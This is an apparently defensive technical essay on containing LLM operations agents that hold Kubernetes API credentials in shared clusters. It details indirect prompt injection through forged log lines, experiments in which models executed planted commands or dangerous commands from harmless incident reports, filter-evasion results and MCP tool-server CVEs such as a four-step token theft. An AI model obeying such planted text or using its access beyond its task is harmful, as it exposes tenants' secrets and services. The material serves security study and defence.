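# Isolating AI agents that hold Kubernetes API access in shared clusters

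## Why a locked-down pod does not contain an agent with API access

An operations agent is a program that uses a large language model to diagnose faults in running infrastructure and, if its owner allows, repair them. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software across a group of machines (a cluster), suits these agents because the workloads already run there and every read or change of the cluster's state goes through one component, the API server. Several teams or customers (tenants) often share a cluster. An agent that looks after a shared cluster holds credentials for it and reads text that other people wrote. If one of those people takes control of the agent, the damage depends far more on what the credentials permit than on how tightly the agent's container is locked down.

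*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes such an agent as working in a loop. The agent gets a goal, reasons over the text it has so far (its context), chooses a tool and its arguments, reads the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met. For example, if an alert reports slow payments, the agent might list the payment service's processes, see one restarting every few minutes, fetch its logs, find an out-of-memory error and raise the memory limit. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. Each result went back into the context and shaped the agent's next choice. This makes the agent useful, but it also gives whoever writes the log some influence over what the agent does next. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, so one bad log line can keep affecting them after the incident is over.

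Most published language-model systems for operations work cannot yet change a running system. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 and found that 14 only advise a human, six investigate with read-only tools, and two can make changes, both through a restricted set of tools or transactions. Companies may well run agents with more authority without publishing them. Even read-only access can be harmful if it lets an agent read a password.

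### Pods, tokens and the API server

A container is a packaged program that shares its machine's operating-system kernel with every other container on that machine. Kubernetes groups one or more containers into a pod and runs the pod on a machine called a node. People usually create pods by writing a Deployment, an object that holds a pod template and the number of copies to run. A controller inside Kubernetes then creates the pods from the template. Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets, which a pod can load as files or environment variables. Pods, Deployments and Secrets each belong to a namespace, which is a named partition of the cluster. In a shared cluster, each tenant typically has its own namespace.

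A program needs an identity to use the API server. Kubernetes gives each pod a ServiceAccount and, by default, places a token for that account inside the pod as a file. The API server checks the token's signature, expiry and intended audience, then treats whoever sent it as the ServiceAccount. Since version 1.22, Kubernetes has issued short-lived tokens that it renews automatically and that stop working when the pod is deleted. This helps against an attacker who copies the token to use elsewhere, but does little against one who steers the agent inside the pod, because the agent always has a fresh token.

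Each request passes up to three checks, in an order that the developers set out in Kubernetes' *Security* documentation for version 1.36:

1. Authentication establishes who is asking.
2. Authorization decides whether that identity may use this verb (get, list, create, patch, delete) on this kind of object in this namespace. The usual mechanism is role-based access control, or RBAC.
3. Admission looks at the content of the requested change and can reject or alter it.

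Admission control applies to requests that create, modify, delete or connect to an object, but not to reads. For reads, RBAC is therefore the only check at the API server that depends on who is requesting what.

A new ServiceAccount can do almost nothing beyond listing the available APIs. An agent has access to other teams' namespaces because an administrator granted it, either with a RoleBinding in each of those namespaces or with one ClusterRoleBinding that covers them all. Such access is ordinary, and the Kubernetes developers' own example of it has a pod in the `dev` namespace listing jobs in the `maintenance` namespace.

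### What the Pod Security Standards examine

A pod can be configured to use its node's files and network and to run with root privileges. The Pod Security Standards are three profiles that limit such settings.

| Profile | What a pod may not ask for | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Nothing is off limits | System workloads that trusted users manage |
| Baseline | The node's own network, process or inter-process namespaces; privileged containers; directories of the node (hostPath volumes); ports on the node; Linux capabilities outside a list of 13; an unconfined seccomp profile; kernel settings outside a safe list | Ordinary, non-critical applications |
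| Restricted | Everything Baseline forbids, and also: running as root; gaining privileges after start-up; any added capability except binding to low-numbered ports; running without a seccomp profile; volume types outside a list of eight | Security-critical applications and less trusted users |

(Capabilities are slices of the root user's power. Seccomp is a kernel filter on the system calls a process may make.)

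An administrator applies a profile by putting a label on a namespace. In `enforce` mode, the API server rejects any pod there that breaks the profile, while the `audit` and `warn` modes only record or report the violation. Enforcement applies only to pods, so the API server accepts a Deployment with a forbidden template and rejects its pods when the controller tries to create them.

Nearly everything in the table concerns the pod and the machine it runs on. No profile restricts which ServiceAccount the pod uses or what RBAC allows that account to do. The Restricted profile, the strictest, permits projected volumes, which Kubernetes uses to mount the account's token in the pod. A pod can therefore pass that profile while holding a token that grants full control of the cluster. The profiles omit these restrictions by design, because many legitimate programs need the API server and RBAC is the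 right place to limit what an identity can do.

### An agent that passes the strictest profile

A hypothetical cluster has three tenants, `payments`, `storefront` and `analytics`, and a separate namespace for the agent, `ops-agent`. The agent's pod runs as a non-root user with every capability dropped, the default seccomp filter on and no access to the node's files. Its namespace enforces the Restricted Pod Security Standard. To let the agent diagnose and fix configuration faults, an administrator has allowed its ServiceAccount to list Secrets and to read and patch Deployments in all three tenants' namespaces. The agent's only tool sends any request the agent composes to the API server.

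Someone on the `analytics` team, or someone who has broken into one of that team's programs, writes an instruction into a log line. The agent reads it and follows it.

The attacker first goes after passwords by having the agent list the Secrets in `payments`. The agent's token is valid, RBAC permits the request, and admission control doesn't apply to reads. The response contains every Secret in the namespace, including its values, so granting `list` without `get` would not have protected them.

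If the agent's pod can reach the internet, the agent can send the passwords to the attacker. If a network rule blocks that, the agent can use the cluster's API to write them into an annotation (a free-text note) on a Deployment in `analytics`, where the attacker can read them.

The attacker can also take the shop offline by patching the number of `storefront` replicas to zero. Another patch can replace the container image in a `payments` Deployment with one the attacker built, unless an admission policy restricts where images come from. The controller then creates new pods from the edited template. These pods run in `payments`, where they can load the namespace's Secrets and use any of its ServiceAccounts. They are subject to the network rules for `payments` instead of those written for the agent.

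The cluster's rules allowed every request the attacker made. The attacker never exploited a kernel flaw, became root or touched a file on the node.

The profiles on the tenants' namespaces, unlike the agent's, do have some effect here, because the new pods must satisfy whatever profile `payments` enforces. If that is Restricted, a template that specifies a privileged container or mounts a directory from the node produces no pods. If `payments` enforces nothing, the attacker can run a privileged pod there, take over the node and read data from other tenants' containers on it. An attacker who can also patch the namespace object could loosen the label first. A later section covers this and other RBAC escalation paths.

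The example shows the difference between two kinds of access that the word "isolation" often conflates, and strict limits on one do not make up for weak limits on the other. Kernel reach is what a program can access through its node's operating system, including host files, other containers and devices. API reach is what it can access through the API server with the requests its credentials permit. The Pod Security Standards limit kernel reach, as do sandboxes such as gVisor and Kata Containers, which put another kernel between the pod and the node. RBAC, admission policies and the choice of where to keep a credential limit API reach.

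An agent with API reach can gain kernel reach by creating a privileged pod in an unprotected namespace. A container that can read the node's files can likewise gain API reach by abusing the credentials of system services there, such as the kubelet, the program through which Kubernetes manages each node. Kernel reach is also a concern for agents that run code they have just written, because ordinary containers share the host's kernel and, as Podala Narasimha notes, a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. But an escape requires a vulnerability or at least a misconfigured pod, while API reach requires only a token and a permissive role, so API reach seems more pressing for an agent with broad credentials.

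OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes what is missing: "A runtime credential is not task authority". The administrator in the example wanted the agent to repair faults, but RBAC can only restrict the token by verb, object and namespace, not by whether a request repairs a fault. The token therefore works just as well for the attacker's task.

### Why designers assume the agent is compromised

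All of that assumed that a log line could take over the agent. This is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker who never talks to the agent plants instructions in content it will read, and the agent follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the attack early on and demonstrated it against real systems, including Microsoft's Bing chat. The developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the attack works because the operator's instructions and the retrieved text end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell which part came from whom.

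In a cluster, the planted text might be in an annotation, a support ticket, a tool description, or a log. Logs are especially suspect in a shared cluster because every tenant's programs write them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats telemetry (logs, metrics and traces) as a channel an adversary can write to.

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem long before language models, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with a nearly true story about a compiler at a timesharing company. The compiler had a licence to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed the write because of the compiler's licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran on authority from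 two sources, its own and its user's, and had no way of keeping them apart.

An operations agent with a broad ServiceAccount is in the same position. Whoever wrote the log line has no rights in `payments`, but the agent does, and the API server checks the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar case with a procurement agent. The audit log in that case looks legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action.

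Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to have the user pass it a capability instead of a bare file name. A capability both identifies the file and carries the user's own permission to write to it. A language model is harder to fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies. Unlike a database, a model has no boundary between instructions and data that a programmer can enforce, because it only predicts the next token. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability, and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks instead.

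The design should therefore assume that the agent is compromised. Podala Narasimha writes, "we grant the attacker the agent". Once an injection succeeds, the attacker chooses every later tool call and all of its arguments. The designer stops trusting the model, its context and any code it writes, but still trusts the API server and the rest of the control plane, the node's kernel, the policy engines and the identity provider, and asks what they would still refuse. David C similarly measures the impact of an injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker held the agent's tools directly. OpenAI asks for controls that stay effective when agents are "mistaken or misaligned", which also covers an agent that does damage without an attacker.

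Models do resist some prompt injections, and David C accepts that marking retrieved text as data makes an attack harder, but an attacker can keep trying. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success near zero. By tuning their attacks through repeated attempts, the researchers got through most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Those results are from October 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, a defence's success against a fixed list of attacks is a poor basis for deciding what a token may do, because the same defence may fail against an attacker who keeps adapting.

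The six agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out using an agent to repair production systems.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A less drastic approach is to limit what an attacker can do after taking over the agent. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, fetch the data and send it to the attacker, but that particular theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

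Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three in one session, without restarting from an empty context, the agent should not run autonomously. Its actions need human approval or another reliable check. Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the internet first, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens internal systems.

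The two formulations differ in the third property. Willison's trifecta is about data theft, so it counts only ways of sending data out. Meta's Rule of Two adds the power to change state, which Willison welcomed as filling a gap in his original idea. This matters a lot in a cluster, because scaling `storefront` to zero changes state but sends no data to anyone, so only the Rule of Two covers it.

Podala Narasimha maps the three properties onto Kubernetes: untrusted content onto the choice of tools, sensitive access onto RBAC and the placement of Secrets, and external communication onto egress policy, which controls the network traffic leaving a pod. This mapping suits data theft over the network. But requests to change cluster state go to the API server over a connection that the agent or its tools need anyway, so RBAC and admission have to stop them, not egress rules.

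Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison pointed out that this was wrong, because an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter, such as the inside of a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply is sound, but it makes [B] very broad. For example, permission to patch a Deployment in another team's production namespace counts as both [B] and [C].

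On that reading, an agent that repairs a shared cluster needs all three properties to do its job. Removing [C] leaves something like the read-only investigators in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, which is an improvement as long as the agent's report cannot expose stolen Secrets to the wrong reader. Removing [A] is hard. Meta's example, an internal coding agent that keeps [B] and [C], filters its inputs by author. But a service's log may contain text typed by its visitors, so knowing which program wrote a line does not establish who chose the words. The remaining option is human approval, but Meta concedes that people sometimes confirm a warning without reading it.

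A stricter rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. An agent that has just read the `analytics` logs could act only in `analytics`. If those logs quoted an anonymous website visitor, the agent could do practically nothing, which no operations team would accept. Applying the rule per tenant is more promising, because an administrator can already do it in RBAC by creating one ServiceAccount for each tenant, with rights only in that tenant's namespace.

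## Forged logs that steer operations agents

An attacker can plant text in the logs an operations agent reads without having an account in the cluster. Web applications routinely log failed requests along with the input that caused the failure, so anyone who can visit a public website can usually insert text into its logs. Two experiments measured how often agents act on such text. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked agents that diagnose faults in running web applications. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, gave eight models cloud logs containing planted commands.

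### From a failed request to a false diagnosis

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsDoom, an attack tool that requires no knowledge of the agent, its model or what the application logs. (AIOps means the use of AI in IT operations.) The tool first crawls the public site and lists every address that accepts input. A fuzzer, a program that sends deliberately malformed requests, then puts the attacker's text into every field it can change at each address, including form values, cookies and the header that names the browser. It also requests pages that don't exist, with the text in the address. Many of these requests fail, and the application logs some of the failures with the text included. The burst of errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent.

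The text that the attacker plants in the log has two parts, called the lead and the body in the paper. The lead gives a plausible cause for the errors that the agent is about to investigate, and the body recommends a fix. In the paper's main example, the lead attributes the errors to outdated encryption support in the web server, and the body recommends adding a software repository and upgrading from it. The attacker controls that repository, so the upgrade can install anything. The text contains no instruction to abandon the agent's task, and it supplies the cause and the fix that the agent is already looking for.

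Unlike this approach, ten cruder stock injections of the "ignore all previous instructions" kind all failed. The researchers tried each one three times in the setting that had proved easiest to attack. In just over half of those runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures.

In one run against SocialNet, a demonstration social network with twenty-odd services on Kubernetes, AIOpsDoom sent 120 requests and left 29 tainted records, which are log lines or other telemetry containing the attacker's text. The resulting errors set off an alert, and an agent built on GPT-4o began to investigate. It read several metrics, fetched the web server's logs, found the attacker's diagnosis and fix there, and adopted both. It also added the server's exact version number, which the attacker had not supplied. True details like this make a false diagnosis more convincing to an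 engineer who has to approve it, which weakens human approval as a check.

The full evaluation covered three applications, two agent designs (ReAct and Flash), two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful fixes: adding the attacker's repository, downgrading a service to a version with known vulnerabilities, and weakening a security setting. Each of the 36 combinations had five trials. Across these 180 trials, the agent chose the attacker's fix 90% of the time, with a rate of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. When the agent checked the system on a schedule instead of responding to an alert, the attack still worked in 11 of 15 trials against Flash with GPT-4.1, the hardest combination to attack.

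"Success" means that the agent proposed or executed a fix that matched the attacker's. The authors used another language model to judge the match and found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. If an agent can only advise, a person must carry out the fix before it causes any harm.

Logging less user text helped only a little. In HotelReservation, a booking system, the attacker could plant text only in request URLs, and URL encoding garbled it, but the attack still worked 82% of the time. (The paper also counts 13 failures in what should be 60 hotel trials, which would make the rate 78%.) In AstronomyShop, an online shop, the fuzzer left only about five or six tainted records per hundred requests, but the attack still succeeded 92% of the time because the agent needs to read only one of them.

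### Commands planted in cloud logs

Pasquini and colleagues tested two models from one company and counted a recommendation as a successful attack. Shah tested models from seven companies in April 2026 and counted the commands the models tried to run. Shah's test set, LogJack, consists of 42 texts placed in real Amazon cloud resources such as application logs, build output and error reports. Thirty-two contain a planted command, such as one that gives a role more permissions or downloads a script and runs it, and the other ten are harmless controls. Each model had tools for reading the resources and running commands, but the test program intercepted the commands before they took effect.

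Each model received each text five times under each of three system prompts. The "active" prompt told the model it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes. The "encouraged" prompt told it to execute any fix it identified. The table shows how often models ran dangerous commands under the active prompt and how often they ran the planted command under the passive prompt.

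| Model | Planted command, active | Any dangerous command, active | Planted command, passive | Any dangerous command on harmless controls, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
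| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The "planted command" columns count a trial only if the first dangerous command the model ran matched the planted one word for word. Shah used a looser standard for "dangerous", identifying such commands with an unvalidated list of text patterns.

As with AIOpsDoom, planted text worked better when it looked like ordinary operations work than when it looked like an attack. GPT-4o resisted a planted command labelled as a system override in all five trials, but ran one that cited a numbered company procedure in all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro once detected that a planted command would send data to a suspicious address, removed the address, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

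When told not to act, most models never or almost never ran the planted command, though Llama still ran it in 30% of trials. The passive prompt can fail because the model may follow the attacker's text instead. If the operator never wants the agent to change anything, removing the tool that runs commands is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Shah recommends limiting tools in this way.

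An attacker can still falsify the agent's report after its tools are removed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested whether text planted in security logs could manipulate GPT-4o mini when it classified log entries, summarised them or recommended a response. Summarising was much more vulnerable than the other two tasks. A read-only agent may therefore give the on-call engineer a false account of what happened, even if it does no damage itself.

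The models also ran dangerous commands without an attacker, after reading harmless control texts. Some of these texts were reports of resolved incidents that included the commands engineers had used. Llama ran dangerous commands in 22 of its 50 control trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in nine. Neither model ran any under the passive prompt. Opus ran dangerous commands slightly more often on controls than on attack texts, so the better evidence of a successful attack on Opus is the 14 of 160 trials in which it ran the planted command word for word.

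### Why filters miss planted log lines

Several companies offer filters that scan text for prompt injection before the model acts on it. Of LogJack's 32 attack texts, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one, which was labelled as a system override, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Protect AI's open-source classifier caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless control. Amazon's Bedrock filter did not inspect the results of tool calls. The other three filters caught the same planted text once Shah removed the log formatting. Shah attributes the misses to the filters' training on blunt phrases and to the timestamps, service names and error traces that make a planted command look like routine operational text.

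Pasquini and colleagues got similar results when they applied three filters to every line their agents read. Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the AIOpsDoom texts, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, flagged 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean input, but filters that flag so little would rarely do so anyway.

Neither experiment involved an attacker who tuned the text to get past a particular filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of twelve defences mentioned in the previous section and summarised by Willison, tested such attacks. Its automated attacks repeatedly propose candidate texts, score them against the defence and write new variants of the best ones. When the attack had access to a filter's confidence score, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model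 Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

Other kinds of defence did no better. Marking off trusted text, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, had kept success rates for a standard set of attacks as low as 1%, but the tuned attack got past both methods more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

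Many of the texts that worked could pass for ordinary company documents. One that got past the Protect AI detector claimed that company policy required deleting a tracking file every time someone rescheduled a meeting. Like AIOpsDoom's lead and body, it presented the harmful step as part of the job. A filter that blocked all such sentences would also block many legitimate instructions.

An outsider who plants log lines has less to work with than Nasr and colleagues did, because the outsider never sees the filter's score. But an attacker can practise against a copy. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. The model was given a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents,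 order a new product and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker who can guess which model and filter an operations agent uses could practise in a similar way.

Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks. That seems right, but the LogJack results suggest that filters help less when the attack is in a log.

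### Removing user text before the agent reads it

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, aims to remove everything that an outside user could have written, so it doesn't have to tell hostile text from harmless text.

Before anyone deploys the agent, AIOpsShield runs the AIOpsDoom crawler and fuzzer against the application, with a unique marker string in place of the attack text. It then searches all the telemetry for the marker. An outsider can fill any field that contains it. For each affected type of log message, a language model writes a pattern that separates the outsider's fields from the rest. An automatic check confirms that the pattern works on the examples, and the authors advise having a person review it too. Telemetry with a strict structure, such as JSON, needs only a schema.

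When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. The original records stay intact for human engineers.

Setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. The authors then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. However, AIOpsShield used the same fuzzer to identify the fields to clean as the attack uses to fill them, so the repeat was unlikely to expose a field that the fuzzer misses. The authors also did not tune the attack against the defence, as Nasr and colleagues would require.

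Pasquini and colleagues answer that the defender has the advantage, because the defender can read the application's source code and add any entry points the crawler missed. This is reasonable for one application with one owner, but it is harder in a shared cluster, where tenants release new versions on their own schedules. Each release may log something new, so someone would have to keep repeating the setup. A hostile tenant also controls the program that writes the log. The attacker on the `analytics` team in the earlier example could write whole log lines in any format, with no trusted template around them. AIOpsShield's guarantees concern outside users, and Pasquini and colleagues say it cannot stop attackers who can poison the agent's other inputs.

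The defence also assumes that a diagnosis rarely depends on what users typed. In a test of this assumption, the Flash agent attempted 12 benchmark tasks three times each, with no attack under way. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. That is encouraging, but all 12 tasks involve either a misconfigured network port or an unregistered database user, and neither fault is related to user input. If an application crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, AIOpsShield would hide the name that explains the crash. The assumption looks safe for infrastructure faults and doubtful for bugs that particular inputs trigger. An operator could send those bugs to a person with access to the original logs.

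### Whether newer models resist

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and LogJack predates the models released in the second half of 2026, so the problem may be going away. There is good evidence of improvement, most of it from attacks written for public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 injection attempts against 13 models. They succeeded against every model, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general capability did.

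Later models do better on a benchmark built from such attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that an attacker has a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once in one attempt and a 1.0% chance in 15. In the tool-use scenarios, which are perhaps the closest to an operations agent's work, the chance was 0.0% in 15 attempts. For most frontier models from other developers, it was between 24% and 53% in 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 8.5% in 15 attempts on almost the same set of attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

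These large gains should make successful attacks rarer. But the competitors wrote the attacks to break other models. Anthropic excludes any model they targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that the 1.0% applies only to attackers who reuse old attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed how much more effective new attacks can be.

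In July, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in a dataset from the 2025 competition. Even their trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. They still wrote that robustness "remains far from solved". The 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, reported two months later, was measured on attacks from the 2026 competitions. That figure is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, which explains some of the difference, but the perfect score on the 2025 attacks did not carry over to the 2026 ones.

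Results don't carry over well between settings either. According to figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, 200 injection attempts all failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach by the 200th attempt was 78.6%. The same model ran 14 planted commands in LogJack. Neither of the September system cards gives a separate result for telemetry, so a score for coding or tool use may not hold for forged logs.

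Not every operator uses the most resistant model. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that attacks compromised the agent in an average of 19.6% of runs across the models it tested.

### What zero successes in 160 trials means

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran LogJack's planted command in 160 trials under the active prompt. Shah reports a 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate with an upper limit of 2.3%. The calculation assumes that trials are independent and that the attack has the same probability *p* of working in each one, so the chance of 160 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^160. That chance falls as *p* rises, and at 2.3% it reaches about 2.5%, the conventional cutoff for one end of a 95% interval.

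The true rate may be far below 2.3%, but the trials can't show this. An attacker with a 2.3% chance per attempt would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts, and about a 90% chance in 100. Attempts take little effort when each one is a failed web request.

The 160 trials also used only 32 different attack texts, each repeated five times. Repeats of the same text tend to give the same result, as GPT-4o's scores of zero out of five and five out of five suggest. If repeats always agreed, Shah would have had only 32 independent observations, and the same formula would give an upper limit of about 11%. The appropriate limit lies somewhere between that and the figure for 160 independent trials.

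The zero counts only trials in which Sonnet ran the planted command. In 31 of the 160 trials, it ran some other dangerous command. The test program stopped each of those trials at that point, so nobody knows whether Sonnet would have run the planted command next. Sonnet ran no dangerous commands in its 50 control trials, which suggests that the planted text contributed to those 31 cases. *INFUSE* also reports a low attack rate for Sonnet 4.6, 3.2%, but a spending cap had cut its runs short, and *INFUSE* warns against reading the figure as robustness.

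The LogJack result justifies choosing Sonnet over Llama for an agent that reads logs. Both models received the same texts in the same test program, and a gap between 0% and 86.2% is far too large to be chance. But the result is not a reason to give the agent a more powerful ServiceAccount, because a real attacker can use texts unlike Shah's.

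## Kubernetes tool servers whose restrictions failed

An operations agent usually reaches the cluster through a tool server, a separate program that carries out its tool calls. Administrators often try to restrict the agent at this server with a read-only mode or a list of permitted tools. Between July 2025 and July 2026, public databases listed eight flaws in two such servers. To exploit them, an attacker must influence which tool the agent calls or what arguments it passes, which they can do by planting a line in a log the agent reads.

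### From a tool call to a cluster command

These servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. The agent's client program requests a list of the server's tools and adds their names, descriptions and arguments to the model's context. To get a pod's logs, the model writes a tool name and a value for each argument. The client sends these to the server, which performs the operation on the cluster and returns the output.

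Some servers perform the operation by building a command for kubectl, the standard command-line program for Kubernetes. Others, such as the kubernetes-mcp-server that Red Hat (2025) describes, call the API directly.

Either way, the request carries the tool server's credentials. On an engineer's laptop, these usually come from a kubeconfig, a file that holds the API server's address and the engineer's own credentials. A tool server running inside the cluster normally uses a ServiceAccount. The API server checks only that identity, regardless of who prompted the request. The documentation for *AKS-MCP*, the tool server for Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service, warns that anyone who can call its tools effectively has all the Azure and Kubernetes privileges of the identity the server runs under.

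### Arguments that reached a shell

The two flawed servers are unrelated but have nearly identical names. One is mcp-server-kubernetes, from the GitHub account Flux159, and the other is mcp-kubernetes-server, from feiskyer.

The first flaw was in Flux159's server. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53355* (2025), an entry in its database of software vulnerabilities, describes how the server inserted tool arguments into text that it passed to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. (A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed vulnerability.) Shells give some characters a special meaning, such as the semicolon, which ends one command and starts another. An argument containing such a character could therefore run a second command with the server process's privileges. That command need not involve Kubernetes and could, for example, read the kubeconfig. Version 2.5.0 fixed the flaw.

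In September 2025 feiskyer's server turned out to have a similar problem. An administrator could start the server with options that disabled writing and deleting, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59376* (2025), it checked only the first part of a command to decide whether it was a write. A version query followed by a deletion passed as a read, and the shell ran both. The problem also let a caller run operating-system commands even in read-only mode, according to *CVE-2025-59377* (2025) in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

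GitLab's entry lists no fixed version. GitLab suggests turning off the server's kubectl and Helm tools (Helm installs packaged applications), or putting a proxy in front of the server that allows only approved subcommands. Turning off the kubectl tool blocks that route, but an agent that investigates faults would lose most of what it needs.

Flux159's server had another shell problem in December 2025, in a tool that runs commands inside pods. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66404* (2025) explains that the tool accepted a command either as a list of words or as one string, and passed strings to a shell without checking them. The entry lists indirect prompt injection as one way to exploit this. The fix in version 2.9.8 helps if another program inserts untrusted text into an otherwise safe command. It helps much less against a compromised agent, because an attacker who chooses every argument can have the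 tool run a harmful program directly.

### A read-only mode that only hid tools

By 2026 Flux159's server had three settings meant to restrict clients to read-only tools, to non-destructive tools, or to tools an administrator named. In May, an advisory reproduced in *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026) by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, disclosed that the server applied these settings when a client asked for the list of tools but not when a client called one, so clients could still call the tools it had hidden. Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found the flaw, CVE-2026-46519.

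In a test on a live cluster, each of the three settings hid the delete tool from the list, but calling the tool directly still deleted a pod. The advisory describes the access control as "effectively cosmetic". The server could also require a token from its clients, but this controlled only who could connect, so a client restricted to reading could still delete.

A model would not normally call a tool missing from its list, but the tool names are public, so planted text can give it the name of one. Some clients may refuse to send such a call, but an attacker who can run code in the agent's pod doesn't need the client. Version 3.6.0 applies the same filter to calls as to the list.

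### One log line and an operator's token

The next flaw, CVE-2026-47250, most closely matches the attack on the hypothetical `analytics` team's cluster. In the example in GitLab's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026), the attacker is a developer who can deploy pods but has no administrator credentials. The victim is an operator whose agent uses Flux159's server and a privileged kubeconfig.

The attack takes four steps:

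1. The developer makes an application write one structured line to its log, containing an instruction for the agent.
2. The operator asks the agent to look at the logs, and the agent follows the instruction. It calls the server's general-purpose kubectl tool with two extra options, one that changes the API server's address and one that turns off the check of that server's certificate.
3. kubectl contacts the attacker's machine as if it were the API server and sends it the operator's token.
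4. The attacker uses the token on the real API server, with all the permissions that RBAC gives the operator's account.

The developer, who started with the right to deploy pods, now has all of the operator's permissions. CIRCL's *GHSA-6MX4-4H42-R8VH* (2026), which reproduces the full advisory, notes that these permissions are typically broad where people use the server to manage clusters. From step 4 on, the attacker doesn't need the agent or the tool server. Restarting the agent or clearing its context would not help, because the attacker already has the token.

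The vulnerable server started kubectl directly, without a shell, and passed the arguments as a list, which is the usual fix for the 2025 flaws. But it accepted any kubectl option, including ordinary ones for connecting to another server. Engineers use both of the options in the attack when debugging clusters with self-signed certificates, so the planted instruction can look like routine troubleshooting. The command itself can be a harmless request to list pods, because kubectl sends the token with its first request, which retrieves the list of APIs the server offers.

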